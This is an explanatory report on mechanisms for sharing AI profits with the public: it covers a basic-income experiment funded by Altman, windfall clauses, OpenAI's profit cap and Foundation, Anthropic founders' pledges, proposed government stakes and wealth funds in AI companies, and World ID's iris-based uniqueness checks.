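Altman has also paid to test a possible remedy. OpenResearch, a non-profit lab that he funds, ran a cash experiment from November 2020 to October 2023, according to University of Chicago Urban Labs. It randomly assigned 1,000 people in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month with no conditions, and a control group of 2,000 to receive $50. Participants were aged 21 to 40 and had household incomes no higher than three times the federal poverty level, according to Pathways to Work, a US government site. New legislation protected them from losing means-tested benefits.

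OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Research grants, some from US public bodies, paid for the design, data collection and analysis. Most of the economists worked at universities, but Elizabeth Rhodes, one of the lead authors, was OpenResearch's research director. OpenResearch's *What would happen if we asked bigger questions?* offers three years of survey data for public use, so critics can redo much of the analysis.

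*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients' income from other sources fell by about $1,500 a year relative to the control group. Their participation in the labour market fell by 2 percentage points, they worked about 1.3 hours less a week, and they did not find better jobs. They were still better off overall because they received $11,400 a year more in transfers than the control group.

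Recipients spent much of the money on basic needs such as food, housing and transport. But the payments did not significantly improve their physical well-being or long-term finances, according to *An OpenAI-Backed Nonprofit Gave $1,000 a Month to Poor People* (2024). Stress, mental distress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but Futurism quoted OpenResearch acknowledging that these effects faded in the second and third years.

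Someone trying to persuade the public to support basic income would not have chosen these findings, so they are good evidence against the simplest suspicion, that Altman paid for a favorable result. Random assignment, separate grants for the analysis and public data would also have made that difficult.

The funders had more influence over the research question. OpenResearch tested a supplement for people on low incomes, which is different from replacing the salary of someone whose occupation has disappeared. Payments to a thousand people spread across two states also could not show how rents or wages would change if everyone received them. Altman was interested in cash, though retraining or a shorter working week might have deserved a trial of the same size.

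### Grants for OpenAI's own ideas

OpenAI now also funds policy research. In April 2026 it published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposed a public wealth fund among other things, and offered grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models. In the paper, OpenAI says the money is for work that "builds on these and related policy ideas", though it also invited people to challenge them. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing potential recipients.

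Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, called the paper marketing presented as policy and accused OpenAI of trying to "consolidate the policy imagination". He wrote two months before that update, so he could not judge what the grants would produce. His concern about OpenAI's influence on the agenda is reasonable even if every recipient is honest, because a researcher with a better idea that OpenAI did not propose, such as a tax it would dislike, is less likely to be funded. The credits also encourage recipients to build their work around OpenAI's models.

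Both companies support outside economists more generally. Anthropic's *Economics* says the company funds external research, and OpenAI lists researchers from Chicago, Berkeley, Harvard and elsewhere whose projects it supports. Many of these economists have reputations that don't depend on either company, and the support may give them better access to the data than they could get alone. But governments would turn to the same economists to judge whether a developer had counted job losses fairly, and those who had accepted the developer's support would have their own conflict of interest.

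## Promises by AI companies to give away profits

No law yet requires an AI company to compensate the workers it displaces, but a company can promise to share its profits before it has any. One such promise is a windfall clause, which binds a company to donate part of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed the idea in *The Windfall Clause*, a short paper from Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed it in a longer report with the same title. No frontier developer has publicly signed such a clause. The closest equivalents are a profit cap that OpenAI adopted in 2019 and later removed, and personal pledges by the founders of Anthropic.

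### How the clause works

The company signs a contract with a distributor, an organisation that would receive the money and spend it for the common good. The amount owed each year depends on the company's profit before income tax as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates below as an illustration and expect a real clause to differ. The dollar figures assume world output of $120 trillion, roughly its current level.

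| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Rate within this band | Owed on a profit of 2% of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| 1–10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $240 billion |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% | None |

As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit within its band, so a company that earns more always keeps more. A company with a profit of 2% of world output, or $2.4 trillion, would owe $250.8 billion, about 10% of its profit. That would be enough to pay everyone on Earth about $30 a year, or to pay about 21 million displaced workers $12,000 each.

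Below the 1% threshold, the clause raises much less. A company with a profit of $1.2 trillion would owe $10.8 billion, or 0.9% of its profit, which is enough for 900,000 workers. The rate is deliberately low, because it roughly matches what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives to charity and because years of small payments would make it harder for the company to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

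### What today's companies would owe

Anthropic would owe nothing. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had an operating loss of $567 million on quarterly revenue of $17 billion (*Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Even if all that revenue were profit, a year at the same rate would bring in $68 billion, or 0.06% of world output, which is below the lowest threshold.

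The chipmaker Nvidia would already have to pay. It earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (November 2026). Four such quarters would total $261 billion, or 0.22% of world output. Nvidia would owe 1% of the $141 billion above the threshold, about $1.4 billion, and it would owe something unless world output exceeded $261 trillion. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote their report, Saudi Aramco was the only company past the threshold.

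"The Windfall Clause" is aimed at firms that build or use AI systems capable of earning a windfall. Nvidia mainly sells hardware to those firms, so a clause signed only by frontier developers would miss the largest profits anyone is currently making from AI.

A clause tied to profit can also pay nothing even when AI displaces many people. If developers compete hard on price, most of the gains go to their customers, and no single developer earns a windfall. The clause also does not discourage displacement the way a charge per displaced worker would, because a company owes the same on a billion dollars earned by replacing clerks as on a billion earned by discovering drugs.

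### The price of signing early

O'Keefe and colleagues estimated what the promise would cost a company that signed in 2019. They assumed a 1% chance that the company would earn $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards and so owe $488 billion a year. Discounting those payments at 10% a year and multiplying by the 1% chance gives a present value of $649 million, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015.

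The legal argument for the clause depends on this low cost. Directors of a company incorporated in Delaware, as many large American ones are, must act in the company's interests, but courts judge a decision by what it could be expected to cost at the time. The 2020 report compares the clause to stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually earned him over $5.3 billion. That would have been absurd pay at a company valued at $100 million earlier that year, but nobody could have known in 2005 what the options would be worth.

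The chance to sign can pass quickly. By the same arithmetic, if the company had a 20% chance of earning those profits starting in ten years, the promise would cost about $340 billion, over 500 times as much, and its directors would struggle to justify that to shareholders. O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive for this reason, and pointed out that a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon. It is probably already late for developers that now tell investors AI will transform the economy within a few years.

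A company that signs might gain goodwill from customers and recruit researchers more easily. O'Keefe and colleagues add that governments may be less likely to tax the company heavily or seize its assets. Maxwell and colleagues described this kind of pre-emption in their work on pollution. The company benefits from the day it signs, while the public may wait decades for any money.

The report gives a precedent from the Belgian Congo, where Union Minière made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalisation, the company offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

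O'Keefe and colleagues support taxing AI profits and suggest that a well-designed global tax should replace the clause. Their best argument for a private promise is that it could help people everywhere, while a national tax mostly benefits citizens of the country that collects it. OpenAI was one of five funders of the 2020 report, and O'Keefe's contact address was at OpenAI, so the proposal had its own conflict of interest. The report does set out the objections at length, and it concludes only that the idea deserves more study.

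### A model of the race to build AI

A windfall clause might also make AI development safer. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) added one to an earlier model of companies racing to build AI that would transform society. Each company has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is also the probability of avoiding a disaster, in which every company gets 0. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a company minds a rival winning, and when it is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

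Suppose two companies know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and *e* is 0.5. The leader will choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. The rival could then overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.2, but its expected payoff would be 0.2, the same as from losing. If the leader were any safer, the rival would prefer to cut its own safety and win. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

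Now suppose both companies pledge half of the prize to good causes, and each values a donated dollar at 80% of a dollar it keeps. The gap between winning and losing shrinks, because the winner keeps less and the loser also values the donation. The leader can therefore raise its safety to 0.72. Despite the pledge, its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65, and the rival's rises from 0.20 to 0.47. With a pledge of about 65%, the leader would choose full safety.

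Bova and colleagues found that companies gain by signing a pledge to donate profits in a wide range of cases, and that they usually gain more when the race is more dangerous, for instance because it has many competitors. In their main example, two companies decide whether to sign before either knows who is ahead. Their formula gives about a 23% chance of disaster without a pledge. Pledging the whole prize eliminates this risk, and both companies are better off if they value a donated dollar at least roughly 60% as much as a dollar they keep. But a leader so far ahead that it would choose full safety anyway gains nothing by signing.

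These results hold only if every competitor signs and keeps its pledge. They also assume a single winner and a disaster that hurts all the companies equally. The pledges in the model are much larger than those in the illustrative schedule, under which a company with a profit of 2% of world output would give away about 10% of that profit. In the example above, a 10% pledge raises the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.44.

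The choice of recipient also matters, because the model assumes that winners and losers value the donations equally. If the money goes to a foundation that the winner controls, both the winner and its rivals may see the donation as almost the same as the winner keeping the money. Losing would then be as bad as it was without the clause, and the leader's safety would stay at 0.4.

### Who controls the terms

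A company that signs a windfall clause prepares the accounts that determine what it owes. O'Keefe and colleagues would take the figure for world output from a body such as the World Bank and count the profits of all subsidiaries, so that a company couldn't hide a windfall by moving it between them. Selling the AI to a company that hadn't signed would do little to reduce what the seller owes, because the sale price would count as profit.

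Spending is harder to police. A developer might have good business reasons to put all its revenue into more computing power, and it could come to dominate the economy without reporting a windfall. Anthropic's filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing payments on a company's market value, which managers can't easily push down without upsetting shareholders. Under that approach, a company could owe money in a year when it made a loss.

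The report recommends giving the public a say in who receives the money, perhaps by electing some of the people who distribute it or letting individuals challenge them in court. But it also suggests letting companies influence the spending, because otherwise they may not sign. US law would do little to limit that influence. Courts apparently do not object when managers direct company donations to their "pet charities", and have not found that managers benefit when the money goes to a charity whose board they sit on.

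If the company doesn't pay, the obvious plaintiff is the distributor, since it is the other party to the contract. A distributor run by the company's own directors is unlikely to sue and could agree to weaken the terms instead, which is an argument for independent trustees. Even an independent distributor might be outmatched by one of the most powerful companies in the world. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the company should pay the distributor's legal fees and give it access to any AI that would help it in court.

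### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI's profit cap is the closest a frontier developer has come to a windfall clause. In 2019 the company changed from a nonprofit into what it called a capped-profit company, controlled by the original nonprofit. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring removed the cap on investors' returns. Investors received ordinary shares, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. According to The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year*, the nonprofit also kept ultimate control.

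Whether the public lost by this depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose investors had put in $10 billion and were entitled to all payouts up to a cap of 100 times that, or $1 trillion. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would get nothing under the cap but $260 billion from a 26% stake. If it paid out $5 trillion, the nonprofit would get $4 trillion under the cap but only $1.3 trillion from the stake. The nonprofit would get the same amount either way if the total payout were about $1.35 trillion. OpenAI's real terms were more complicated, and a stake can shrink when a company issues new shares. Still, the nonprofit exchanged most of an extreme windfall for a share of more ordinary success, and O'Keefe and colleagues designed their clause for extreme windfalls.

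In a letter to employees in May 2025, Altman wrote that the cap had made sense when it looked as though one AI developer might dominate, but not in a world with many. Competition also makes it harder for a capped company to raise money, because investors can choose a rival without a cap. The 2020 report had warned that a windfall clause might shift investment this way. OpenAI needed huge amounts of capital, and if it had kept the cap and failed to raise that capital, it would have had little profit to give away.

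The way OpenAI removed the cap is more troubling than its reasons for doing so. The company, its investors and the nonprofit's board negotiated the new terms, and several of the nonprofit's directors, including Altman, also had roles or interests in the company. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the deal and obtained some conditions before letting it proceed. No other outside party had a formal say, although the money above the cap was supposed to benefit all of humanity.

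### The OpenAI Foundation's wealth and spending

The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing, which showed that it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity at the end of 2025 and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02% of those assets. Nearly all of it went to 208 community organisations as grants they could spend as they liked, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

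The OpenAI Foundation's spending has since grown quickly. In March 2026 it said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including early money from a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. By December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

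A billion dollars is 0.6% of what the OpenAI Foundation owned at the end of 2025. US law generally requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion for the Foundation, but it isn't classed as a private foundation. It has a fair excuse for starting slowly, though the excuse will get weaker each year. Its wealth is almost entirely in OpenAI shares, and it began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. *Come build the OpenAI Foundation* also describes its team as still small.

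Displaced workers have no particular claim on any of this money. The Foundation could spend all of it on Alzheimer's research and still fulfil its charitable purpose. It has set aside an initial $250 million for AI's economic effects, as Siddarth and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba announced on its behalf in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pledges $250 Million to Help AI-Disrupted Workers* reports that the money will pay for independent measurement and forecasting, support for workers and communities, and work on sharing AI's gains more broadly.

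If OpenAI's value fell by 1%, the Foundation's equity would lose $1.4 billion, more than five times the cost of that programme. So the Foundation has a financial stake in what legislators do with the independent measurements of job losses it pays for. It could reduce this conflict by gradually selling its OpenAI shares and investing elsewhere, though it might then have less influence over the company.

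The OpenAI Foundation describes itself as a separate corporation that "operates independently". But when the restructuring took effect, almost all its directors also sat on the company's board, including Altman and the chair, Bret Taylor. One argument for this overlap is that a charity that controls an AI company can make it put safety ahead of profit only if the charity's directors know what the company is doing. The overlap is harder to defend when the same people decide how much the Foundation should spend on addressing harm that the company's products cause.

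### The pledges of Anthropic's founders

Amodei wrote in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He added that employees had promised shares worth billions of dollars and that Anthropic had committed to match those donations.

These pledges could produce money much sooner than a windfall clause because they don't depend on the company's profits. A founder with $10 billion in shares would give away $8 billion even if Anthropic's profits never reached 0.1% of world output. But the founders choose when to give and to whom, and Amodei did not say whether the pledges are legally binding. O'Keefe and colleagues describe both binding and non-binding pledges. The Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise more than half of their wealth, is not binding, whereas the Founders Pledge commits technology entrepreneurs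 to donate a percentage of what they receive when they sell their shares.

Giving away 80% also reduces the founders' conflict of interest by less than it seems. It shows that they don't mainly want the money for themselves, but a founder who cares deeply about a cause has almost as much reason to want the shares to rise as one who plans to spend the money on personal luxuries.

The pledges cover only the founders' own shares, and outside investors own most of Anthropic. If the founders together held 10% of the company, for example, they would give away 8% of its value, compared with the 26% of OpenAI that its Foundation received.

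## Public wealth funds and government stakes in AI companies

Pledges and charitable foundations let AI companies and their founders decide who gets the money, whereas a public wealth fund would leave that decision to the state. OpenAI proposed such a fund in April 2026, and by July it was reportedly discussing giving the US government 5% of its shares. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own a 50% stake in the largest AI companies. Public ownership would mean that the government profits from the companies it regulates.

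### What OpenAI proposed in April

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, a paper by OpenAI's global affairs team, proposes a public wealth fund. The fund would invest in AI companies and in other firms that adopt the technology, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. AI companies would provide part of the starting money, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). The paper doesn't specify the amount. It says policymakers and AI companies should work out together how best to seed the fund, in a passage quoted by Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The companies would therefore help decide the size of their own contribution.

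OpenAI also suggests taxing automated labour and shifting from payroll taxes towards taxes on capital gains and corporate income. American workers and their employers together owe 15.3% of most wages in payroll taxes, which help pay for Social Security. When someone earning $60,000 loses her job to AI, the government loses about $9,200 a year in payroll tax, just as she starts to need support. A tax on automated labour could replace that money. It would also make displacement more expensive, though this would affect OpenAI only if the tax fell on developers or deterred their customers.

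Under a third proposal, unemployment payments and wage insurance would rise automatically when a measure of displacement reached a preset threshold, then fall back once conditions stabilised. A small change in the measure near that threshold can save or cost whoever funds the payments billions.

OpenAI describes the ideas in its paper as "intentionally early and exploratory", and a discussion paper doesn't need the detail of a bill. Mitchell, in *Policy Analysis*, still gives the paper one point out of five for enforcement and describes it as voluntary throughout. Calling it voluntary is harsh on the tax proposals, since taxes are compulsory, but it fits the fund's starting money, which OpenAI leaves to negotiation.

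### The 5% and 50% proposals

Altman first suggested a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025. The talks had produced no terms by June 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. On 5 June, Trump said that the government might take stakes in companies like OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. He said this would make the public "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that Trump had voluntary stakes in mind, but said he and Sanders weren't far apart on the economics. Neither plan had a clear legal mechanism, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*.

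Sanders published the text of his bill on 18 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, and put the shares in a fund. The money would go to dividends, housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). An independent commission would manage the fund, according to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026). The government would have as many board seats as the other owners and could, in Sanders's words, "block decisions that hurt our citizens". Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) quotes those words but argues for a different route to the same goals.

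The tax would apply to AI companies with annual revenue of at least $200 million, according to 凤凰网's *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税，设立主权财富基金* (2026). A company that reached that threshold would owe half its shares, so firms near it would have good reason to stop growing or split up.

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake. Altman wanted every leading US developer to put the same share of its equity into a common fund, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign of agreeing, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The Decoder described the talks as "conceptual" and said the plan might need an act of Congress. As far as is publicly known, by early December 2026 OpenAI and the government had not reached a deal and Sanders's bill had not become law.

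Anthropic has taken a different approach. Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* cites a CNBC report that the administration had not discussed a stake with the company. Amodei's June 2026 policy proposals include a UBI and wage insurance, which replaces part of the pay people lose when they have to take a worse-paid job. Neither requires the government to own shares in AI companies, though both would still need funding. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also argued for "universal pre-distributive capital accounts". These would give people assets early on, so that they own part of the gains from AI as those gains arise, with priority for workers whose jobs are exposed. If the accounts held mainly AI shares, they would raise some of the same problems as a wealth fund.

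### What each American would receive

OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 valued it at $852 billion, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.6 billion. Sanders's office valued his fund at $7 trillion. That is half the value of the companies it covers, so together they must be worth about $14 trillion, far more than OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI alone. The middle row of the table applies Altman's 5% to the same group. The table divides each fund among 342 million Americans, with an assumed annual payout of 4% of its value.

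| Proposal | Value of the fund | Share per person | Payment per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
| 5% of all the companies in Sanders's estimate | $700 billion | $2,050 | $82 |
| 50% of those companies | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 |

Sanders promises $1,000 a year, assuming a first payout of 5%. His total is also uncertain because investors might value the companies less if government directors could block their decisions.

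Even if OpenAI became ten times as valuable, the 5% stake would pay each American only about $50 a year. Paying only displaced workers would allow larger payments, but at today's valuation the stake would support just 142,000 of them at $12,000 a year. Sanders's fund would support about 23 million.

Altman once proposed a much larger contribution. Gardels quotes his earlier plan to tax companies above a certain size at 2.5% of their market value every year, payable in shares. Two years of that tax would produce about as much as the 5% stake. If the fund kept all its shares, it would own roughly 22% of each company after ten years and would reach Sanders's figure of half after about 27, slowly enough for investors to adjust.

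OpenAI spends heavily and is unlikely to pay dividends soon, so a fund holding its shares would have to sell some each year to pay anyone. A fund with $42.6 billion in shares could do this easily, but a $7 trillion fund would have to sell $280 billion a year, which might push share prices down.

### Linking people's income to AI share prices

Salvaggio objects that OpenAI's fund would in effect enrol every citizen in an AI mutual fund and link social programmes to the industry's success. Voters might then oppose a law that protected them from AI, because the law would also reduce their income.

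This conflict grows with the size of the fund. Suppose a new safety law cut the value of AI companies by 10%. Under Sanders's plan, each person would lose $82 a year, or $328 for a family of four, enough for some families to notice. If the fund held only 5% of OpenAI, as Altman has discussed, each person would lose 50 cents, which is unlikely to turn anyone against the law. Salvaggio's objection is therefore much stronger against a generous fund than against one that small.

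Linking people's income to AI can also help protect them against lost wages. If AI takes over a large part of the economy, wages may fall while AI companies become more valuable, and a fund that owns shares in those companies would then pay more just when people needed it. Workers can't easily insure against the loss of a whole occupation, and shares in the companies replacing them are a rough substitute. But, like a windfall clause, the shares would pay little if price competition kept developers' profits low, and they would protect workers even less in a crash that destroyed both AI share prices and jobs.

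The fund proposed in OpenAI's paper would reduce the danger by investing in many kinds of company. If it started with a gift of OpenAI shares, it would have to sell most of them to follow that plan, and would need permission to do so. OpenAI might prefer a loyal long-term shareholder, especially if it needed to raise more capital.

### The government as owner and regulator

The US government already decides when some AI models come out. In late June 2026 OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and commerce secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly warned Altman against releasing it without approval. News of the talks about a 5% government stake came six days later. Axios noted that a stake would give the government a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit a release.

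A 5% stake would give the government a small direct financial interest. If holding back a model reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the government would lose $4.3 billion, less than a thousandth of what it spends in a year. The government already has a reason to want companies to succeed, because it takes 21% of their taxable profits. Under Sanders's plan, a rule that reduced the value of all the companies by 10% would cost the fund $700 billion, about a tenth of annual federal spending.

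Politicians may care about the share price for other reasons. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, quotes Trump's promise that "the public will become very rich". A president who had said this would not want to announce a safety measure that sent the shares down, even if the Treasury lost little. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that part-ownership would also give the government an incentive to make sure AI companies never fail. This matters for companies that lose money and have promised huge spending on computing, because a government that has told citizens they own part of a company would find it harder to refuse a bailout.

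A stake could also make the government more demanding. SiliconANGLE (2026) suggests that it might let the White House regulate AI labs' research and sales more actively. The "golden share" that US Steel gave the government to win approval for a merger lets officials veto factory closures. Sanders wants that kind of control over AI companies. An administration might well use it for safety, but could also use it to reward its friends. A commentary by CEPR, a Washington think tank, opposes an AI wealth fund partly because it would give Trump's allies more power. In *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, Ma (2026) reports that David Sacks, until recently Trump's AI adviser, also attacked the Sanders plan and warned against nationalisation.

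Sanders proposes an independent commission, which would keep the shares away from officials who approve models. Its independence would depend on who appointed its members and whether the president could remove them. Non-voting shares would prevent the government from interfering directly as an owner, but it would still have a political interest in a high share price.

If only OpenAI gave shares, the government would gain by favouring it over competitors such as Anthropic or a small start-up in contracts and approvals. Altman's plan for every leading developer to give 5% would reduce this problem among the large companies, but not for those outside the scheme. It would also cost his rivals more than it cost OpenAI. Google's parent company is worth well over $1 trillion, so its 5% would exceed $50 billion, and much of its value comes from advertising.

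### A gift before a stock market listing

By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. OpenAI also faced an investigation by 42 state attorneys general. Investors told Axios the stake looked like a publicity stunt, and one who had invested in both companies called it a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. Zuckerman suggests that the companies may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit.

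Such insurance could easily pay for itself. The existing owners would keep 95% of the company, so they would break even if the gift raised OpenAI's value by about 5.3%, from $852 billion to $897 billion. Faster approval of new models, a lower risk of hostile laws, or new investors' belief that Washington would rescue the company might achieve that. The OpenAI Foundation would bear about $11 billion of the gift if all the owners contributed in proportion to their stakes.

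The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because Altman raised the idea more than a year before the GPT-5.6 delay and so can't have invented it in response. He also supported giving shares in large companies to the public before OpenAI was planning a listing. But a sincere proposal can become more useful to a company as its circumstances change. OpenAI could reduce suspicion by giving the shares to a trust unconditionally, without negotiating with the officials who are deciding when it may release its products.

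### Why Alaska's fund is different

Altman's model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend. Alaskans created the fund by constitutional amendment in 1976, and it received its first money the following year, according to Universal Asset Owners. The amendment requires the state to save at least a quarter of its mineral royalties and similar income. Alaska owns the land beneath its largest oil fields, so companies that pump the oil owe the state a share under their leases. The payments therefore don't depend on the companies' generosity, and the companies can't present them as favours that deserve something in return.

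The fund also helps Alaskans depend less on oil by investing the royalties in other assets. Norway does the same on a much larger scale. Its fund manages more than $2 trillion, or over $390,000 per citizen, and Zuckerman says it invests in thousands of companies around the world to reduce the country's dependence on petroleum. An American fund that simply held the AI shares it received would instead make citizens more dependent on the industry that may be displacing them.

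Sanders argues that the public deserves a share of AI profits because the models learned from the collective work of the country's writers, artists and other creators. This treats AI as something like Alaska's oil. The moral argument is reasonable, but the legal comparison is weak. Alaska owned its oil, whereas the US government doesn't own most of the books and websites that developers used, and many of the authors live in other countries. Congress can still tax AI companies, because a tax doesn't require a claim to a company's raw materials. Sanders's tax and Altman's old 2.5% levy would both set the amount in law, which makes them closer to Alaska's system than a negotiated gift would be.

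A legal right to a fund's shares does not guarantee a dividend. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund but leaves the annual payment to politicians, and in 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help with a budget crisis. If the US paid displaced workers from a fund, they would need a legal right to the payments as well as to the shares.

### The critics and OpenAI's lobbying record

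Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote on X that OpenAI's April proposals were major political projects that would not happen on their own, and on that basis called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him and several people who were less dismissive. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate but thought its paper deserved to be taken seriously. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, said the ideas were not wrong but that OpenAI had not supplied the mechanisms to carry them out. She had heard most of the ideas in the Senate in 2023 and 2024.

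The critics have good evidence in OpenAI's record on safety rules. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required outside audits, incident reports and safety protocols for the most capable models, and it proposed a public computing cluster. OpenAI opposed it and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio points out that OpenAI's 2026 paper calls for audits, incident reporting and wider access to AI. He also says OpenAI tried to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act. He acknowledges that the company may have objected to the details of SB 1047, or to a state rather than the federal government making the rules.

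The more recent record is similar. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Goldman that the paper improved on OpenAI's earlier ones and made some good suggestions. But he pointed to Leading the Future, a political group whose largest donor was Brockman. It campaigned against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Calvin has also accused OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine SB 53, a later California law on AI transparency. He says Encode was one of the critics OpenAI targeted, so he is a party to that dispute.

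"Nihilism" is still too strong a word. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 when the government asked, and in July Altman proposed a US-led international forum to set AI standards. OpenAI seems to accept some rules, prefer them at the federal or international level, and oppose particular bills that would bind it sooner.

It is also weak evidence about redistribution, because none of these laws would have taxed AI companies or paid displaced workers. In October 2025, OpenAI told the White House science office that American leadership in AI would create more well-paid jobs (OpenAI, 2025). Six months later it proposed a safety net for mass displacement. Both positions can be right, since building data centres creates jobs while the software that runs in them removes others, but OpenAI chose the more welcome one for its submission to the government. Leicht suggested that the industry should put its political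 money and lobbying skill behind an agenda like the one in the paper. Backing a specific tax or fund in Congress, with a stated rate, would be better evidence of OpenAI's intentions than another paper.

### Whether a small stake is better than nothing

Current law doesn't require AI companies to give the public any shares, so even 5% would be an improvement. Gardels thinks suspicion of the industry's motives is warranted, but he also blames politicians for leaving the big ideas to technology companies. Equity also has a practical advantage over a tax on profits, because a company that is losing money owes nothing under such a tax, even though its shares may already be worth hundreds of billions. The value of the government's 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel rose by nearly 400% in less than a year, according to Axios, though most chip shares were also rising.

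Critics who would rather tax the companies have to explain how they would get a tax through Congress. Supporters of the stake should consider whether accepting it would make such a law less likely, as Maxwell and colleagues' work on pollution suggests it could. In the table, Sanders's plan would pay each American $820 a year, while 5% of OpenAI would pay $5. If accepting the smaller stake reduced the chance of something like Sanders's plan by more than 0.6 percentage points, the average American would be worse off. If every company in his estimate gave 5%, the stakes would be worth accepting unless they reduced that chance by more than 10 percentage points.

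## How World ID verifies that a person is unique

A public fund that paid every citizen would have to know who had already claimed. World addresses this by comparing each newcomer's irises with those of everyone already enrolled. The comparison can wrongly reject an honest newcomer or miss someone who enrols twice, and whoever controls it can make one error less common by making the other more common.

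### Enrolment

Enrolment has five steps:

1. The Orb photographs the person's face and both eyes, using near-infrared light for the irises.
2. It checks that a living person is present, and not a photograph or a false eye. Its sensors include a thermal camera, according to Hackaday's *The World ID Orb and the Question of What Defines a Person* (2023).
3. Software finds the iris in each image, ignores anything an eyelid or eyelash covers, and unrolls the ring into a rectangle. Filters then measure the texture at many points and record two bits for each. The result is the iris code, a string of more than 10,000 bits.
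4. The system compares the new code with every code already enrolled.
5. If none matches, the person receives a World ID, which is stored on their phone.

Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption* quotes a statement from World that the Orb encrypts the images, sends them to the person's phone and then deletes its own copy. Regulators in several countries have objected to how World handles consent and deletion.

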